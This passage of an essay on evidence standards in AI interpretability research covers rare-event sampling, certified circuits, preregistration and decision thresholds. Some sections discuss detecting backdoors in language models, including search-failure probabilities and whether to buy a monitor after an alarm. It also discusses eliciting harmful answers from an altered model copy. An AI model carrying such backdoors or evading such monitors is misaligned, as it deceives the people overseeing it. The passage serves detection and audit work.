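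Building that altered model required examples of unsafe text. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, need no examples of the event. They train a copy of the model to make the event more likely, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 small and a Gemma-2 model, some as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, estimates from 128 samples were usually within a factor of about 16. Even with the training included, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in its most favourable tests.

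A limited sampling budget also has to cover many prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes taking a few samples per prompt, then using those results and the similarities between prompts to decide which prompts to sample more. This follows the same sequence as a permissive search followed by a strict test.

None of these estimates identifies a mechanism, but the sampling methods also produce examples of the behaviour. A researcher can take a harmful answer from the altered copy, feed it with its prompt into the original model, and look for the circuit there, since the copy may produce the answer in another way. One such example can establish that the model contains the mechanism and help the researcher guess what triggers it. Activation extrapolation can indicate that a behaviour is possible, but it produces no example to patch.

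## How strict the requirement should be for each kind of claim

How often a finding should recur, and in which contexts, depends on the scope of the claim. For example, one harmful answer can prove that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, but even a million safe answers can't prove that the mechanism is absent.

| Scope of the claim | What it must survive | What doesn't matter | What would refute it |
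|---|---|---|---|
| This input | A rerun of the same prompt, and a second type of ablation | Other prompts, wordings and models | The effect turns out to come from the ablation itself |
| Something this model can do | Reproduction of one well-controlled case | How often the mechanism acts | The case turns out to be an artefact |
| How this model does a task | Inputs and wordings sampled from the stated range, and other analysis settings | Other training runs, if the tests on this model are thorough | A kind of input within the range that the model handles differently |
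| How models of this kind do it | The same tests on models from several training seeds | Whether the parts sit in the same place | Too many models that do the task another way |
| Absence of a mechanism | Searches with tools that find planted examples | More ordinary inputs through the same tool | One example |

A claim that an SAE feature is a basic unit of the model also has to survive retraining the SAE from a new seed.

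### One case, a sample or a search

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues match claims to evidence using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. The lowest rung is association, such as when a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request. The second is intervention, where changing the layer changes how often the model refuses. The highest is counterfactuals, such as the claim that changing the layer would have made the model refuse a particular prompt.

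The ladder puts claims about a single input at the top, and Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable in practice. That seems too pessimistic for a fixed network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. The researcher would still be uncertain which replacement value to use and what the activation represents.

One case of a model doing something is enough to show that it can, if the controls are good and someone else can reproduce the case from the published prompt, weights and code.

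A claim about how a model does a task should be tested on a random sample of the inputs it covers. If the mechanism recurs on all of 59 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it recurs on at least 95% of the range. Raising that to 99% of the range at the same confidence takes 299 inputs. The inputs have to be drawn independently from the whole range, so 59 names in one template can't support a claim about sentences in general. If the claim also gives a component a role, such as "the addition head", Quirke argues that it needs content-matched controls too.

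Researchers often leave unclear the range of contexts their claims cover. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the method had shown. One common pattern was generalising from a single set of prompts. The count depends on how Joshi and colleagues interpreted verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the problem to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

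Claims about models in general also depend on the range of models tested. Trott points out that cognitive science long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Nine training runs of a small Pythia model are similarly a poor sample of language models, though they are a reasonable sample of that model's training runs.

Claims of absence gain the least from repeated agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a certain backdoor, and a 50% chance that the search method can't detect backdoors of that kind. If the method can detect them, each search finds the backdoor half the time. One failed search lowers the probability of a backdoor to 7.7%. Ten lower it to 5.3%, and further searches barely change it. Testing the method on planted backdoors helps more. If a search finds 90% of them, a single failure lowers the probability from 10% to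 about 1.1%, provided that the planted backdoors resemble real ones.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

For claims about how one model does a task, *Certified Circuits* offers a mathematical guarantee of stability. Its procedure works with any method that turns a dataset into a circuit.

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and find a circuit using the examples that remain.
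2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the share of circuits that contain each component.
3. Certify a component as inside the circuit if its share is above a threshold $\tau$, and as outside if it is missing from more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits. Make no decision about the rest, and leave them out.

A statistical correction keeps the chance of any error from the random sampling below 0.1%. The guarantee then covers any combination of up to $r$ additions, deletions and replacements in the original dataset, where

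$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

If someone changes $r$ examples, the random deletion removes all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, and the search then runs on the same data as before. A component's share can therefore change by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$.

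In the main experiments on image classifiers, $\tau$ was 0.95 and $p_{\text{del}}$ was 0.6, so the guarantee covered a single changed image. For GPT-2 small, it covered 8 to 59 changed prompts, depending on the task and settings.

According to the paper, the certified circuit stays the same after these changes, but the proof shows only that each certified component would still appear in most of the circuits. With the image settings, one changed image could lower a component's share from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority but below the threshold for certification.

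The largest guarantees also depend on deleting almost all of the prompts. The researchers used 100 prompts to find each GPT-2 circuit, so a deletion probability of 0.99 leaves one prompt on average. More than a third of the subsets would be empty, and the result depends on how the procedure treats those. Apart from the empty subsets, certification at this setting is close to a consensus rule over per-input circuits with $P = 0.95$, and it misses rare mechanisms for the same reason. The procedure would certify a component that matters on only one of the 100 prompts as outside the circuit, because that prompt survives in about 1% of subsets.

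Certification can add little computing time. Finding one circuit in an image model took 1.0 second without certification and 2.4 seconds with it, because the program scored each image once and reused the scores for all 1,000 subsets. Repeating the whole search for each subset took about 1,007 seconds. Methods such as ACDC couldn't reuse scores this way, because their decision about each edge depends on the edges they have already removed.

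On three GPT-2 tasks, certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits on new prompts of the same kind, with 38% to 75% fewer edges. The image results are harder to interpret because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model 7%, but a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would have scored 100%.

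The certificate doesn't cover a different search method, another type of ablation or a retrained model. It also doesn't rule out an error that recurs on every subset. If a search favours MLP blocks regardless of the task, those blocks will receive nearly all the votes, and the procedure will certify them.

### When to investigate and when to rely

However a researcher measures the evidence, someone still has to decide how much is enough. Doctors face the same problem. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes evidence as a continuum and action as a yes-or-no choice, with a threshold connecting the two. In the best-known version, by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, a doctor compares the expected results of treating and not treating a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* gives the formulas. If $B$ is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and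 $H$ is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H + B}.$$

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* describes two thresholds for the probability of disease when a diagnostic test is available. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders the test between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

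The same reasoning applies to a suspected mechanism. Suppose an audit finds one feature that suggests a backdoor, and 1% of such alarms turn out to be real. A real backdoor would cost the company \$10 million, and a monitor that would block it costs \$50,000. A researcher can find out whether this one is real in a day, for \$1,000.

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm and rely on the model being safe | 1% of \$10 million = \$100,000 |
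| Buy the monitor without investigating | \$50,000 |
| Investigate, and buy the monitor only if the alarm is real | \$1,000 + 1% of \$50,000 = \$1,500 |

The alarm is probably false, but the evidence still justifies investigation, which is the cheapest choice at any probability of a backdoor between about 0.01% and 98%. Although the feature is 99% likely to be harmless, the company shouldn't rely on the model without the monitor unless the probability of a backdoor is below 0.5%.

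If the investigation misses one in ten real backdoors, its expected cost rises to about \$11,450, which is still the lowest. A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 0.1%, so the company can reasonably do without the monitor for this feature, though it has learned nothing about mechanisms that never raised an alarm.

The decision is simpler if there is no monitor to buy. Investigating is worthwhile whenever the probability of the mechanism times the harm that finding it would prevent exceeds the cost of looking. Relying on a claim is reasonable only if the probability that it is wrong times the resulting loss is acceptable. These dollar figures are invented, and real harms are hard to price, but a rough estimate is often enough because the two thresholds can be so far apart.

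No single recurrence threshold suits both decisions, and it is unclear who should choose the threshold for each. The argument from inductive risk is that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because accepting a hypothesis means accepting the risk that it is wrong. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen (2021) maintains that the argument's defenders haven't answered two objections. Richard Jeffrey objected that a scientist's task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Isaac Levi objected that the argument doesn't properly distinguish deciding what to believe from deciding what to do.

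Both objections are reasons for interpretability researchers to report the evidence and let the company or regulator apply its own threshold. A consensus rule can prevent this, because if a researcher publishes only the components that passed $P = 0.5$, a safety team that would have investigated anything above 1% can't recover the rest. Researchers can avoid this by publishing how often each component recurred and which contexts they tested.

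### Stating the assumptions

A recurrence figure also depends on identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the proposed mechanism as the cause. More tests of the same kind won't check these assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that authors should state them. For example, a researcher who patches a head may assume that patching doesn't activate a parallel route to the answer. A large patching effect doesn't show that this is true, even if it recurs on a thousand prompts.

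They would require five things of any paper that makes a causal claim:

- The abstract says that the claim is causal.
- It names the strategy for identifying the cause, such as activation patching.
- A numbered section lists the assumptions and the reasons for believing them.
- For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
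- The authors discuss what would follow if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found no section of this kind in any of them. Six discussed their assumptions in part and four not at all. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required, and three did so partially. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover different methods, and one person coded all ten.

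A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but it adds almost no evidence. The two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed any section in the body of a paper. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

The audit is too harsh on at least one paper. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never dealt with the possibility of parallel routes in the IOI circuit, but their paper did report the backup name movers. It did not clearly list which conclusions depended on there being no further backups, and that omission is a good argument for the proposal.

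Lin and Liu respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, by saying that authors who hold this view can describe their results without causal language. They are more concerned that the new sections will become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to check for real tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a more uniform format, in which every claim lists its nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes so that software can recompute the scores. It acknowledges that some judgments, such as whether steering "works", may depend on arbitrary thresholds, but argues that guidelines can still be useful if they cover most studies.

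### Fixing the pass mark in advance

Disclosure doesn't stop a researcher from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. Suppose a false claim has a 30% chance of passing under any one group of analysis settings. A researcher who tries ten independent groups and reports the best result has a 97% chance of reporting a pass. McCann argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis so that a researcher can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

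Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after their replication crisis, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats their reforms as a precedent for interpretability. Mahale followed the practice in *Explanation Multiplicity*, fixing the thresholds before the main experiment and drafting two abstracts so that neither outcome could later be presented as a surprise. The paper reports the failure of one prediction, that statements drawn from real circuits would be no more or less stable than those from random circuits.

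A pass mark can measure the wrong thing even when the researcher sets it in advance. Mahale predicted that the statements would disagree more often than the circuits' answers did, by more than 10 percentage points. The overall gap was 33 points, so the prediction passed, but the gap fell short of 10 points at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reports both results because the overall figure alone would have been misleading. Similarly, requiring 80% recurrence for a claim about what a model *can* do would be a mistake, even if the researcher chose that threshold before running the tests.

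Preregistration also can't prevent researchers from leaving failed studies unpublished. As a remedy, *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) points to registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before any results exist. A machine-learning workshop tried this format in 2020. The paper also reports finding no evidence that its own program for enforcing the preregistration rules had ever run.

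### Would strict standards slow discovery?

A researcher often can't set a sensible pass mark because nobody yet knows what to measure. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on summary statistics, and that careful measurement is worth little if the number doesn't track the property of interest. In one of their team's projects, a change to SAE training looked promising on the summary statistics until they inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

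They also argue that some observations are convincing without statistics. When Robert Hooke saw cells under a microscope in the seventeenth century, the pattern was too intricate to be noise or a flaw in the lens. The cells would have been real even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens first and not reported them.

This argument supports existence claims well, since one striking case can be enough to establish them. It does not support claims about how common something is, because selective reporting can badly distort the evidence for those. Hooke's picture showed that cells exist, but not that all living things consist of them. Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is very easy to fool oneself, and that a striking pattern may come from the input instead of the network, as it largely did for the BERT neuron that seemed to be about songs.

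Researchers can protect exploratory work by labelling it as exploratory. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a more formal template, in which researchers state in advance which analyses will test a hypothesis and which will only suggest one, and disclose how many prompts and models they have already tried. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend using probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations, to generate hypotheses, and then testing those hypotheses with interventions.

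Labelling takes little effort, so the objection is a weak reason to lower the standard for general claims, though it is a stronger reason not to apply that standard to everything researchers publish. The main risk is that later papers will cite a preliminary finding as an established one. To prevent that, researchers should state in the label what is still missing, for example "one prompt, one type of ablation, not yet tested on other wordings".
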